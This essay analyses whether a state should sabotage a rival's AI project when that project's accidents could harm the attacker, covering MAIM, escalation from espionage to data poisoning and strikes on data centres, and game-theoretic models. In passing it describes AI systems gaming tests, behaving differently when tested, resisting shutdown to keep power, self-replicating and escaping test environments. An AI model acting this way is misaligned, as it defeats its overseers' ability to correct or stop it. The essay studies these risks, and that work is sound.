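# Sabotaging a rival's AI project when its accidents could reach the attacker

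## Sabotage between AI rivals and accidents that cross borders

Sabotage of an AI project is any deliberate interference by one state with another state's work on artificial intelligence. The term covers hidden tampering with software or data, cyberattacks, and missile strikes on data centres, the buildings full of specialised chips where developers train and run AI systems. A state might sabotage a rival to stop it from getting too far ahead or from building something that nobody can control. But an attack that delays a project may also change how carefully the rival builds afterwards.

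Suppose state B is training the most capable AI system yet, and most of the work runs at one very large site. State A's hackers disable the cooling there and ruin the chips. B loses perhaps a year, but it still has its researchers, its code and most of its money. It also has a strong reason to hurry, so it finds chips elsewhere, restarts the work and drops several months of planned safety testing. The system it releases has a fault that the testing might have caught. Within weeks, the system is disrupting banks and power grids in both A and B.

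A may still have been right to attack. B's original system might have had the same fault, in which case A at least gained a year, or B might have used a working system to dominate A. But A may also have made a fairly safe project unsafe and then suffered the consequences.

The case is invented, but its targets are real. Large AI data centres stand at known addresses and draw hundreds of megawatts of power (Help Net Security, *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*, 2026). One site in Indiana uses an estimated 751 megawatts and the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors. On 1 March 2026 Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain. A quieter method is "poisoning", or planting corrupt material in the data from which a system learns. Help Net Security also describes research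 which found that the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs stays nearly constant however large the training set grows.

### Misalignment and loss of control

Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. They run it on vast numbers of examples and tasks, and automatically adjust it towards results that score well. Misalignment occurs when the resulting system pursues goals they did not intend.

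Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe two ways training can fail to produce the behaviour developers want. First, the score used in training is only a stand-in for what the developers want, and capable systems often find ways to earn it without doing the thing it stands for. For instance, a program that earns its score by passing software tests might learn to alter the tests. Second, training rewards what a system does and reveals little about why. Systems with many different goals can behave equally well in training and then behave differently in a new setting. Testing before release should catch some of these problems, though less than one would hope, because the most advanced systems can frequently tell when someone is testing them and sometimes adjust what they do.

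A misaligned system could do harm without being hostile to anyone, for example by consuming resources that people need. Rendall and colleagues also give the standard argument for expecting such a system to resist correction: whatever its goal, it is more likely to achieve it if it has more power and resources and nobody switches it off.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. Definitions differ mainly in how severe the situation must be. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, reserve the term for cases where a system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) treats loss of control as a matter of degree, and notes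 that a chatbot which gets around one of its own safeguards technically counts. The severe cases are the ones that matter between states. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that even these vary in outcome, and that permanent loss of control would not always mean extinction.

Misalignment and loss of control can occur separately. A misaligned system does no damage if engineers spot the fault in the laboratory and shut the system down. People can also lose control without a fault in training. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security by a safety researcher and two technology executives, gives some examples: companies and armies may come to depend too heavily on automated decisions to reverse them, or a single person may release a powerful system without safeguards. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points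 out that enough disruption can leave humans without control even when no machine has gained it.

An accident in B could reach A because a trained AI system is a set of files that will run on suitable hardware in any country. Rendall and colleagues expect that a system far more capable than people could spread copies of itself through the internet as computer viruses do now, break into critical systems, or persuade people to keep it running. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine copies in scattered data centres that fund themselves through cyber theft, much as North Korea has raised billions. A less capable system could still cause trouble abroad if its owner had connected it to networks that foreign banks, hospitals or power companies rely on.

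Two states have shared exposure when an accident in one state's AI project also harms the other. The degree of exposure varies and is uncertain, partly because the accident itself is uncertain. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 40 per cent gave at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, doubts that rogue AI will ever overthrow governments by military force, but he takes seriously the recent cases of AI agents escaping their test environments and hacking companies. He also accepts that poorly controlled AI poses large-scale threats well short of a takeover, which is enough for shared exposure.

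### Why a state might attack

One motive for sabotage is fear that a rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on every other state. The main worry is superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* explains how a small lead might grow into an unassailable one. A country automates AI research, its systems design better systems that speed up the research further, and the country converts its widening lead into economic, industrial and finally military superiority. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate the early stage with a rough calculation involving 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace. Even if these copies made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. The leader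 might then learn to find hidden missile submarines, or build a missile defence good enough to remove the threat of nuclear retaliation.

Many analysts doubt it would go this way. Delaney himself notes that an attempt to disable a nuclear arsenal would probably miss some of it, possibly dozens of warheads. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, finds that a state that built artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across a wide variety of tasks) would still have to turn it into wealth and power, and might fail.

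A government's decision to attack, though, depends more on what it believes about its rival's prospects than on whether that belief is correct. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, attribute an all-out race to the expectation that whoever reaches AGI first will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. The same expectation could prompt a preventive attack, which is meant to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage rather than to respond to an attack under way.

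The other motive is fear of an accident. If the United States built a superintelligence and failed to control it, the system could disempower both the United States and China. Delaney notes that this would be no better for China than American domination. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also gives fear of domination and fear of an accident as possible motives for sabotage.

The same project can raise both fears, domination and an accident, because outsiders (and perhaps insiders) cannot tell in advance whether its builders will keep control. Delaying the project by a year gives a government that fears domination another year to catch up. The delay is worth much less to a government that fears an accident if the same accident, or a worse one, happens afterward.

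Policy analysts now discuss such attacks openly. A CNAS report recommends that Washington run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. In passages that TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes, the report's author, Jacob Stokes, suggests that cyber sabotage might not provoke large-scale retaliation and describes missiles and bombs as the most dangerous option. In an angry response from Chinese state media, Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers?* called talk of force against civilian infrastructure indistinguishable from terrorism and pointed out that both countries have nuclear weapons. Because of those weapons, Rendall and colleagues find it hard to picture either country going to war over a rival's apparently harmless research, although they think a visible runaway in AI progress could change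 this.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues published the best-known proposal built on these fears, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, states deter one another from bidding for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any attempt. The proposal's reasoning is that if B builds a very powerful system, A's survival is in danger from the system if B loses control of it, and from B otherwise. A therefore has reason to disable the project in either case, and because B can foresee this, B does better not to make the attempt.

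The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. MAIM's threat is smaller because it targets an AI project rather than a population. A state also has to act earlier under MAIM, before its rival finishes the system, whereas a nuclear power retaliates after an attack.

The proposal lists the possible measures in order of escalation. The first is espionage, by which a state learns what its rival is building and where. The second is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers tamper with the system, its training data or its chips so that the finished product performs poorly and nobody is sure why. The third is overt cyberattacks, for instance on cooling equipment or nearby power plants, whose effects the victim can see. The fourth is physical strikes on data centres, which the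 three authors think will probably be unnecessary. The last is broader hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this is already the default situation between the AI powers, because attack is so much easier than defence. No one can currently shield an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and the site would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. They think the situation still needs to be maintained, so they want states to make the steps of escalation clear to each other, build large data centres away from cities, and allow inspections so that rivals can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. They expect the stalemate to postpone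 superintelligence and prevent many losses of control, but not to last for decades.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says the standoff can be stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and is able to sabotage it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, regard deterrence as promising because it slows both sides down, but they warn that better security could block covert sabotage and cyberattack. That would leave missiles as the only threat, which they consider dangerously unstable.

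Delaney breaks the prediction into three steps, taking China as the attacker for simplicity. He gives about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence, about 60 per cent that China would then attack effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and about 60 per cent that the United States would then back down. Multiplied together, these come to roughly 25 per cent. The figures are one analyst's judgement, useful mainly for showing how many things must happen for the prediction to come true. Success in an attack is measured by the length of the delay. In discussing whether MAIM would be a good thing, Delaney considers the chance that researchers use the extra time to solve alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals their developers intend.

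### Two questions

If deterrence holds, nobody attacks and B never has to rebuild. The opening case becomes difficult when deterrence fails and A must decide whether to carry out its threat. Two questions are then easy to confuse, but small changes to the case distinguish them.

The first question is whether shared exposure changes A's decision to attack. It does if A would decide differently in a case where an accident in B's system would stay inside B, perhaps because B runs it on a sealed network, with everything else unchanged.

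Now suppose that A is again exposed to B's accidents, but B rebuilds as carefully as before, with all the testing it had planned. If this changes A's decision, the decision depends on how the attack affects B's safety work, and A has to judge whether a delay is worth a less safe rival system. Rendall and colleagues give some reason to expect this trade-off. They argue that AGI is faster and easier to develop without regard for safety, and that a race would divert time and money from safety research. Evidence is needed to establish whether an attack has the same effect as a race, and a government could believe that it does and still think the delay worthwhile.

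There are three views on how shared exposure to an accident affects the case for sabotage. One is that it is a reason to attack, because a state that its rival's accident could reach has more to lose by leaving the project alone. Another is that it is a reason to hold back, because an attack may lead to a more dangerous system whose failure would also reach the attacker. The third is that it makes no difference, because a catastrophe that harms the leader and the follower equally gives neither a reason to prefer one position to the other.

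## Whether a shared danger is a reason to attack or to hold back

Writers on both sides of the dispute over sabotage accept that a failed superintelligence in one country could ruin the others. They disagree about whether an attack would make such a catastrophe less likely.

### Sabotage as self-defence

A treaty or a long friendship might reassure A about B's intentions, but those intentions would no longer decide what B's system did if B lost control of it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore regard a loss of control in any one state as a danger to all of them. They also expect rivalry to make governments more willing to risk losing control. The threat of sabotage is meant to counter this, since a government that expects a reckless project to be sabotaged has less reason to start it.

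Six months after the proposal appeared, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They worry most about an "intelligence recursion", the point at which AI systems take over AI research, because people would then supervise very little of the work. A state that tried it might gain an overwhelming lead or lose control, perhaps soon after starting. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that even the state's allies would have reason for grave concern, because a loss of control would threaten them too. If so, shared exposure gives more governments a motive to interfere, including allies such as Britain or Japan that might otherwise put up with American dominance.

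Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, objected that threats to sabotage AI projects are "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that such threats are self-defence. They see the bid for total dominance as the coercive act, and argue that a state threatening to sabotage it is trying to preserve a balance of power. They concede that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave provocation. But they expect opinion to change as security officials grasp what is at stake, and point out that mutual assured destruction would also have sounded absurd in 1930.

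This reply applies better to a rival that wants to dominate than to one that is merely careless. A company in B might start a recursion to sell better software. A would still be in danger and could still claim self-defence, but it would have a weaker excuse for starting with sabotage, since B might welcome a warning or help with testing. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to talk and to inspect each other's data centres, but they doubt that wary rivals would accept inspections, or keep to a voluntary halt, unless refusing would lead to something worse.

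### What happens if the rival carries on

Many critics doubt that sabotage would stop a determined government. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that B can rebuild a destroyed data centre or move its training to another one, and might eventually put the work underground. They also think that B could deter the attack. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and a Chinese leader might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear retaliation.

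David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, examines the methods of attack one at a time in his essay for MIRI, *Refining MAIM*. If A's hackers corrupted B's system during training, B's developers would probably notice, because they track performance closely at this stage, and go back to the last good copy. Malware that destroys equipment can leave most of it working. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. AI chips sit in many buildings with different equipment and operators, who could switch off the power once they saw what was happening. A would also struggle to hit enough of the targets with missiles, and would have to be willing to fire them.

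Abecassis has also watched tabletop exercises in which participants play governments and companies. The American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both. He had not seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development. He admits that the sample is limited, and a game is only as realistic as its designers' guesses about what sabotage does. Still, the results match his analysis of sabotage methods, which found that they would delay B but probably not stop it.

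Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat would be worth making even if B were determined to build superintelligence no matter what. States would threaten to attack projects that used the most dangerous methods, above all a recursion, which would give B a reason to choose less risky ones. Even if nobody attacked, B would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would leave less for research. And if B fortified its sites and refused every offer to negotiate, other governments would have ample evidence of its intentions and could justifiably consider what Hendrycks and Khoja call "sober next steps".

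The pressure towards safer methods works only if B believes that A can tell which methods B is using, because caution that A cannot see does not protect B from sabotage. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM's proponents underestimate how hard it is to observe a rival's progress. Safety is probably even harder to observe. A satellite can show how large a data centre is, but to judge safety A would need to know what B's engineers found in their tests and whether they delayed the release because of it.

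Hendrycks and Khoja assume that money spent on guards, concrete and secure networks comes out of research. They do not discuss how this could affect safety research. If B is determined to finish, it may well cut testing first and keep paying for whatever makes the system work.

### Buying time for a joint slowdown

Delaney's case for sabotage does not depend on ending the rival's project. China would use threats, and attacks if necessary, to bring the United States to an agreement to develop AI slowly together. Each country could still disrupt the other's work if it broke the terms. Besides reducing the danger of domination, the agreement would reduce the danger of an accident by giving researchers more time to learn how to control the systems.

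Delaney's estimate of about 25 per cent rests on three probabilities. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will fear a sole American superintelligence. He thinks its government will understand AI better as the effects become visible, but officials may still dismiss talk of decisive advantages as futurism, and many influential people in China doubt that today's language models lead to superintelligence at all. He gives a 60 per cent chance of an effective Chinese attack, because the strategic logic looks strong to him but starting one would be hard for both China's leaders and its institutions. He also gives a 60 per cent chance that Washington would back down. He argues that American voters care little about achieving dominance and a great deal about avoiding nuclear war, although politicians might refuse to yield for fear of looking weak.

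The same figures put the chance of a worse result, in which China attacks effectively but the United States refuses to back down, at 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 17 per cent. Some of those cases would end in war. In others the United States would keep building under attack, and a hurried, less careful project is most likely then. On Delaney's numbers, China's attacks would fail to win a slowdown about twice for every three times they succeeded.

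Delaney compares three outcomes to judge whether sabotage would be desirable. The first is a nuclear war that begins with attacks on AI projects. The second is a successful slowdown, whose value is the probability that researchers solve alignment with the extra time, multiplied by the value of a future that the United States and China share. The third is an American race without Chinese interference, whose value is the probability that researchers solve alignment without the extra time, multiplied by the value of a future that the United States dominates. He says that someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible without a long pause should favour forcing the slowdown, even if that means some missile strikes, and that someone who thinks nuclear winter is likely and terrible enough should put avoiding war first. He acknowledges that milder outcomes are possible, including continued racing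 without a war, but he does not assign them values. A government deciding whether to attack would need to assign a value to an attack that delays the United States but wins no agreement and makes the Americans hurry more.

The attacker also has to slow down. China's own AI could escape control too, and stopping the American project would not prevent that. Delaney expects that if China were worried enough to attack, it would also agree to restrain itself in return for American restraint, which would make it easier for Washington to give way. He thinks the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American projects while expanding its own.

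A government's choice of method depends on which danger it fears. In the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of MAIM suggests that stealing a rival's model is arguably a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the rival's lead. Theft would help China if it feared domination, but it would increase the danger of an accident, because two countries would then be running a system that its own builders might not be able to control. Delaney also mentions planting hidden faults in American systems, or claiming to have planted them, so that the United States could not trust its own models with military work. A bluff might make American engineers check their systems more thoroughly, but a real fault could survive the checks and cause the accident that China wanted to prevent.

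### If every superintelligence would be fatal

People who think that any superintelligence built soon would kill everyone might seem to have the best reason to sabotage a project to build one. If the rival then rushed to rebuild, the haste could not add much to a risk they already consider close to certain, so they would see any delay as a gain.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI expect that building superintelligence in the near future would by default lead to a loss of control, probably ending in human extinction. Yet they do not favour a world in which states threaten sabotage to keep one another's AI weak. They compare that world with three alternatives and rate the risks of each.

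| Path for AI development | Risk of losing control | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|
| States threaten to sabotage each other's projects | Mid | High |
| The United States races to dominate AI | High | High |
| Governments leave AI companies mostly alone | High | Mid |
| States build the means to stop dangerous AI work, then halt it together | Low | Low |

Barnett and Scher expect threats of sabotage to reduce the danger of losing control, compared with a race or with light regulation, but they still much prefer a joint halt. One reason is that even if the United States and China could somehow convince each other that neither would seek domination, both might still rush to superintelligence for economic reasons and lose control of it. They also wonder how long sabotage would keep working. Each attack uses up a method and teaches the victim to defend against it, so the attacker might eventually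 run out.

Abecassis suggests states should draw the line much earlier. A state that waits for automated AI research to begin has very little time to notice it and respond. Factories that make advanced chips, and large concentrations of those chips, are easier to watch. Forbidding them would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

In a 2023 article in *TIME*, MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, but he proposed this to enforce an international moratorium that would also apply to the countries doing the bombing. Barnett and Scher want their halt to last until researchers have good reason to think they can continue safely, which might take decades. An attack that merely postpones B's system does not provide that, and if the system is still fatal when B finishes it a year late, everyone has gained only that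 year.

A less pessimistic government might value a delay for more than the extra time, because researchers elsewhere could discover in the meantime how to make systems like B's safe. B might then use what they learned, but A cannot count on this unless B is willing to wait for the research. Otherwise, the safety case for attacking depends on stopping the project altogether or forcing B into an agreement.

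### The case for holding back

An attack can also change the debate inside B. Its leaders may have disagreed beforehand about whether A was dangerous, but afterwards the officials who wanted to move faster can cite the damage as evidence that it is.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use a simple game to show why such beliefs matter. Each of two states chooses whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 10 points. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Racing alone scores so much less than joint restraint because the winner still risks a war, a loss of control and the collapse of its own political system. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. A state does best by holding back if it expects its rival to hold back, and by racing if it expects its rival to race. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma,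 by contrast, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does.

If p is the probability that the rival holds back, a state expects 10p points from holding back and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from racing. Holding back is therefore better whenever p is more than one in nine, and the two sides need even less trust if a race would be worse for everyone. The points are only illustrative, but they show why Katzke and Futerman think that inspections could be far from perfect and still keep both sides from racing.

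Their game does not include sabotage as a move, but it suggests what an attack might do. B's estimate of p depends on how A behaves, and a cyberattack on B's main data centre is evidence that A is trying to get ahead. If the estimate falls below one in nine, B races. A could say that it attacked only to make both sides stop, but B would have little reason to believe this while A's own laboratories stayed open. A would do better to announce its terms in advance and accept the same limits itself, which is close to the agreement Delaney describes.

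In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, a government sees the danger of an accident clearly and still goes ahead. The United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its superintelligence. It also thinks that, if it stops, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, with equally bad results for the United States. A government concerned only with its own survival will continue. A Chinese attack would probably raise the 20 per cent estimate. The United States might then accept a loss-of-control risk of 15 or even 20 per cent to finish sooner, and China would be exposed to all of that risk.

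Katzke and Futerman also argue that the two dangers tend to grow together. AI could give one state a decisive military advantage only if its abilities improved very quickly, since rivals would otherwise keep up. Quick improvement leaves little time to develop methods of control, and methods that worked on one system may fail on a far more capable successor. Competition also shifts researchers from work on control to work on capability. Supporters of sabotage can use this reasoning, because it means that the projects most likely to produce domination are also the most likely to go wrong. But it counts against sabotage that removes B's lead without stopping its project, because that would create a very close race. A state with a comfortable lead can use some of it for testing, whereas Katzke and Futerman expect a very close race to leave no time for this.

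Patell and Guest (2026) note in *Demonstrating Restraint* that foreign governments alarmed by American progress might develop and use AI more and more recklessly to keep pace. A government that had just lost a data centre to sabotage would presumably have at least as much reason to do so.

Most of their paper is about how the United States might calm those fears by committing not to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. That promise is hard to make believable, because a United States with overwhelming power might no longer care about the penalties for breaking it, and a later president might want different things from the one who made it. Patell and Guest think the promise could still help, because rivals will be unsure whether AI can bring dominance and whether the United States would abuse it. A modest reassurance might be enough to keep them from war. One idea in the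 paper is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how American AI systems should behave.

Such a promise addresses only one motive for attacking. China might be convinced that the United States would never use superintelligence against it and still fear that the United States would lose control of the technology. To ease that fear, American laboratories would have to let outsiders see how they test their systems and what would make them stop development.

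### Resilience instead of sabotage

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, of RAND, expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields. If so, there will be no single moment when one country can dominate the rest, and no obvious time to attack. He also thinks the threat of sabotage is hard to believe, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and neither is likely to have good enough intelligence to justify starting a war.

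He takes accidents seriously, but he expects a series of separate emergencies, some of them very dangerous. In these, AI systems cause unintended harm, or terrorists use them to attack power grids or make pathogens. The recent cases of AI agents escaping their test environments and hacking companies are small examples of such accidents. Bombing another country's data centres would do little about most of these emergencies.

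Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects and work together on risks that both fear, such as AI-assisted biological weapons. He also wants the United States to collect more intelligence on foreign AI, including signs that a system is escaping control, and to invest enough to avoid falling far behind. The main part of his plan is resilience, which means preparing society to withstand AI failures and attacks through better cybersecurity, protected infrastructure, disaster recovery, and practice in running essential services when some systems are down.

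Frelinger and Mueller also propose resilience, in a plan that borrows from measures that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways of countering an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. Their aim is to avoid disaster whatever course the technology takes, rather than to win the race or slow it. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, adds a competitive reason for resilience. He measures a country's success by its gains from AI minus its losses from accidents, misuse and disruption, so the country that copes best with failures may come out ahead.

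Unlike sabotage, resilience does not require A to know what B is building. Banks in A that can keep working through an AI-driven cyberattack are safer whether the fault began in B, in A or somewhere else. A's preparations also give B no reason to skip its safety tests. They would help most with accidents from which a society can recover. If Barnett and Scher are right about superintelligence, there will be no recovery, and stronger banks and power grids will make little difference. Much of the disagreement between MIRI and RAND is therefore about how bad the worst accident would be.

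Advocates of resilience and of MAIM disagree about how heavily to protect data centres. Mazarr would hide, disperse and strengthen them so that nobody is tempted to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation, and they would treat a rival that fortifies its sites and refuses to negotiate as belligerent. Delaney's list of recommendations for anyone who prefers MAIM to a race includes deliberately stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity. Rivals could then see what was going on and, if it alarmed them, use hackers instead of missiles. But a laboratory that is easy for a foreign government to hack may also be easier for criminals to steal from.

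Governments may be less inclined to attack than any of these plans assume. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) take a political angle, using a set of factors that affect the risk of preventive war and three scenarios for how one might start, and judge the overall probability of war to be low. War appears more likely if a state already has AGI and wants to remain the only one than if a state is trying to stop a rival from getting there first. Most writers on MAIM instead have in mind an attack by the country that is behind. Katzke and Futerman cite a simulation game in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

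If Burdette and Demelash are right, the state under attack would often be a follower hurrying to catch up, and it would know from the leader's example that AGI was possible. These seem like poor conditions for careful engineering.

### The danger that restraint leaves in place

Holding back does not by itself make B's system safer. If B has already decided to skip its tests, it will skip them whether or not A attacks, and A will suffer from the resulting accident. Supporters of sabotage can fairly say that if A holds back in this case, it is only waiting to be hurt.

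Katzke and Futerman propose that states agree not to build superintelligence and check that everyone complies. They think checking would be feasible because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see, and would look different from most civilian AI work. They acknowledge that this could change if developers learned to train such systems with much less computing power, or with chips spread over many sites. They also doubt that the agreement would need much enforcement, because once leaders understood how dangerous a race was, the prospect of conflict might be enough to make them comply.

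MAIM also relies on that prospect, so the two sides are closer than they first appear. Hendrycks and Khoja want deterrence to lead to inspections and agreements, and Katzke and Futerman expect agreements to hold partly because cheating could start a war. The practical difference is that MAIM requires states to prepare for sabotage and say openly what would provoke it. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues fear that each side would then watch the other with near paranoia, and that a misreading could start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would tempt frightened states to attack under any policy. They think agreed warnings and a graduated series of smaller steps would make a mistake less likely.

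Without an agreement, A has to compare B's present accident risk with the risk after an attack. Restraint makes the most sense when B is fairly careful now and an attack would make it much less careful, and the least sense when B is already reckless and an attack has a good chance of ending the project. How much B's accident risk would have to rise before an attack stopped being worthwhile depends on how long the attack would delay the project and how much of the harm would reach A.

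### Who considers the rushed rebuild

Several of these writers discuss rebuilding, mostly as a reason to doubt that sabotage works. Wildeford and Delaney mention replacement data centres, and the MIRI essay mentions restarted training runs. Both pieces consider how much an attack would slow the project, but not whether the new system would be less safe than the old one. In a later essay, Delaney imagines the United States continuing its project under attack in underground or scattered data centres, but he too asks only how much time and money this would cost.

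The reasons to expect a less safe system come from work on other subjects. Katzke and Futerman explain how a race draws effort away from control, but they treat preventive strikes as a danger of the race and do not discuss what happens to the project after a strike. Patell and Guest make their remark about recklessness in a footnote and say it is not a focus of their paper. Barnett and Scher warn that countries could still rush under a regime of mutual threats, but they describe a rush for profit.

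Hendrycks and Khoja come closest to taking a position on how a threatened rival would change its methods, and they expect the methods to become safer. In their view, B would avoid a recursion because it knew that starting one would provoke an attack. This is plausible while the attack is only a threat, since B can still avoid it by going more slowly. Once A has attacked, B has lost months of work and may see automated research as the fastest way to make up the lost time, provided it still has enough chips.

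## The argument that a shared catastrophe deters no one

David Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that governments in a race will not take more care as the possible catastrophe gets worse, although supporters and opponents of sabotage both expect them to. If a failed AI system would hurt the winner and the loser equally, a state cannot escape the harm by coming second, so the harm gives it no reason to let its rival go first.

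Tan, a finance scholar, circulated the paper in December 2025 and revised it in May 2026. It is about when a state deploys its own AI system, and he does not model sabotage. But if he is right about deployment, a government's fear of a shared accident may have less influence on its other decisions too.

### How the catastrophe cancels

Tan imagines two states racing to deploy AGI. The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. The leader pays an investment cost, I. There is a probability π that its system works safely, in which case the leader wins a prize worth V. Otherwise the system causes a catastrophe that costs each state C (Tan writes D). If the follower gets no share of the prize, the expected payoffs are:

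Leader: πV − (1 − π)C − I

Follower: −(1 − π)C

Suppose the investment is 10, the chance of safe success is 0.8, the prize is worth 100 and the catastrophe would mean a loss of 500 for each state. The leader can expect 80 − 100 − 10, or −30, and the follower can expect −100. Both lose on average, but the leader does better by 70. If the loss is 1,000 instead, the expected payoffs fall to −130 and −200, and the leader still does better by 70.

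The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)C, appears in the payoffs for both leading and following, so it cancels out when a state compares them. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. A state does better by leading whenever πV is greater than I. With I = 10 and π = 0.8, that means whenever the prize, V, exceeds 12.5.

He then works out when the leader could expect a net gain from deployment, counting the risk of catastrophe. The prize must exceed (I + (1 − π)C)/π, which does depend on C.

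| Cost of the catastrophe to each state | A state deploys once the prize exceeds | Deployment is worth its expected cost once the prize exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 500 | 12.5 | 137.5 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 |

Tan calls the gap between the two thresholds the "suicide region", because a state whose prize falls inside it deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. The gap widens as C grows, so in this version of the model a worse catastrophe does not make anyone deploy sooner, but it does mean that states expect to lose from more of their deployments. A leader that waited for the higher threshold would still be ignoring the follower's losses. If C is 500, the prize would have to exceed 262.5 to justify deployment once the harm to both states is counted.

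The probability of failure still affects how long Tan's states wait, but only because a failed system wins no prize. If the chance of safe success were 0.5, a state would wait until the prize exceeded 20.

With a prize of 100 and a catastrophe of 500, both states would be better off if nobody deployed, since each would then get zero, but neither can ensure this alone. Tan assumes that the rival will keep moving towards deployment once the race is under way, and that its system would be just as likely to fail. A state that holds back therefore gives up the prize and remains in the same danger.

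Cancellation also requires that an accident abroad harm a state as much as one at home. Suppose A would lose 500 if its own system failed, but only 250 if B's did. Going first would then add 50 to A's expected losses, and A would wait until the prize exceeded 75. If B's accidents could not reach A, A would wait until the prize exceeded 137.5. Tan leaves unequal exposure to future research, but his formulas suggest that partial exposure would restore some of the caution that full exposure removes.

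### The contrast with nuclear weapons

Tan compares the AI race with a nuclear standoff, in which fear of catastrophe is supposed to deter attack. In the nuclear case, π is the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons before the enemy can retaliate. A state that holds its fire survives and gets a payoff of zero. The catastrophe therefore appears only in the payoff from attacking, with no corresponding loss in the payoff from holding fire to cancel it.

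The prize from a first strike must now exceed (I + (1 − π)C)/π. If the enemy can hide enough missiles to make retaliation likely, π is small and the threshold is very high. With π at 0.1 and the investment still at 10, the threshold rises from 4,600 to 9,100 when C doubles from 500 to 1,000, so a more destructive war is harder to justify starting. Tan, writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, concludes that mutual destruction is no longer a deterrent in an AI race but "merely a baseline condition".

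Much of this contrast comes from what Tan assumes about the rival. His nuclear state expects its enemy to hold fire if it does the same, while his AI state expects its rival to carry on. A nuclear state that was certain its enemy was about to launch could not make itself safe by waiting either, and might strike first. Conversely, an AI state that could rely on its rival to wait would be in the position of Tan's nuclear state, and the size of the catastrophe would matter again.

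Winning the AGI race could still bring more than winning a nuclear war. An attacker cannot win a victory worth having against a nuclear power that can always retaliate. Tan expects a safe AGI to dominate the follower so completely that the follower could not retaliate. If some of the follower's nuclear weapons survived, as Delaney expects, winning would be worth less than Tan supposes.

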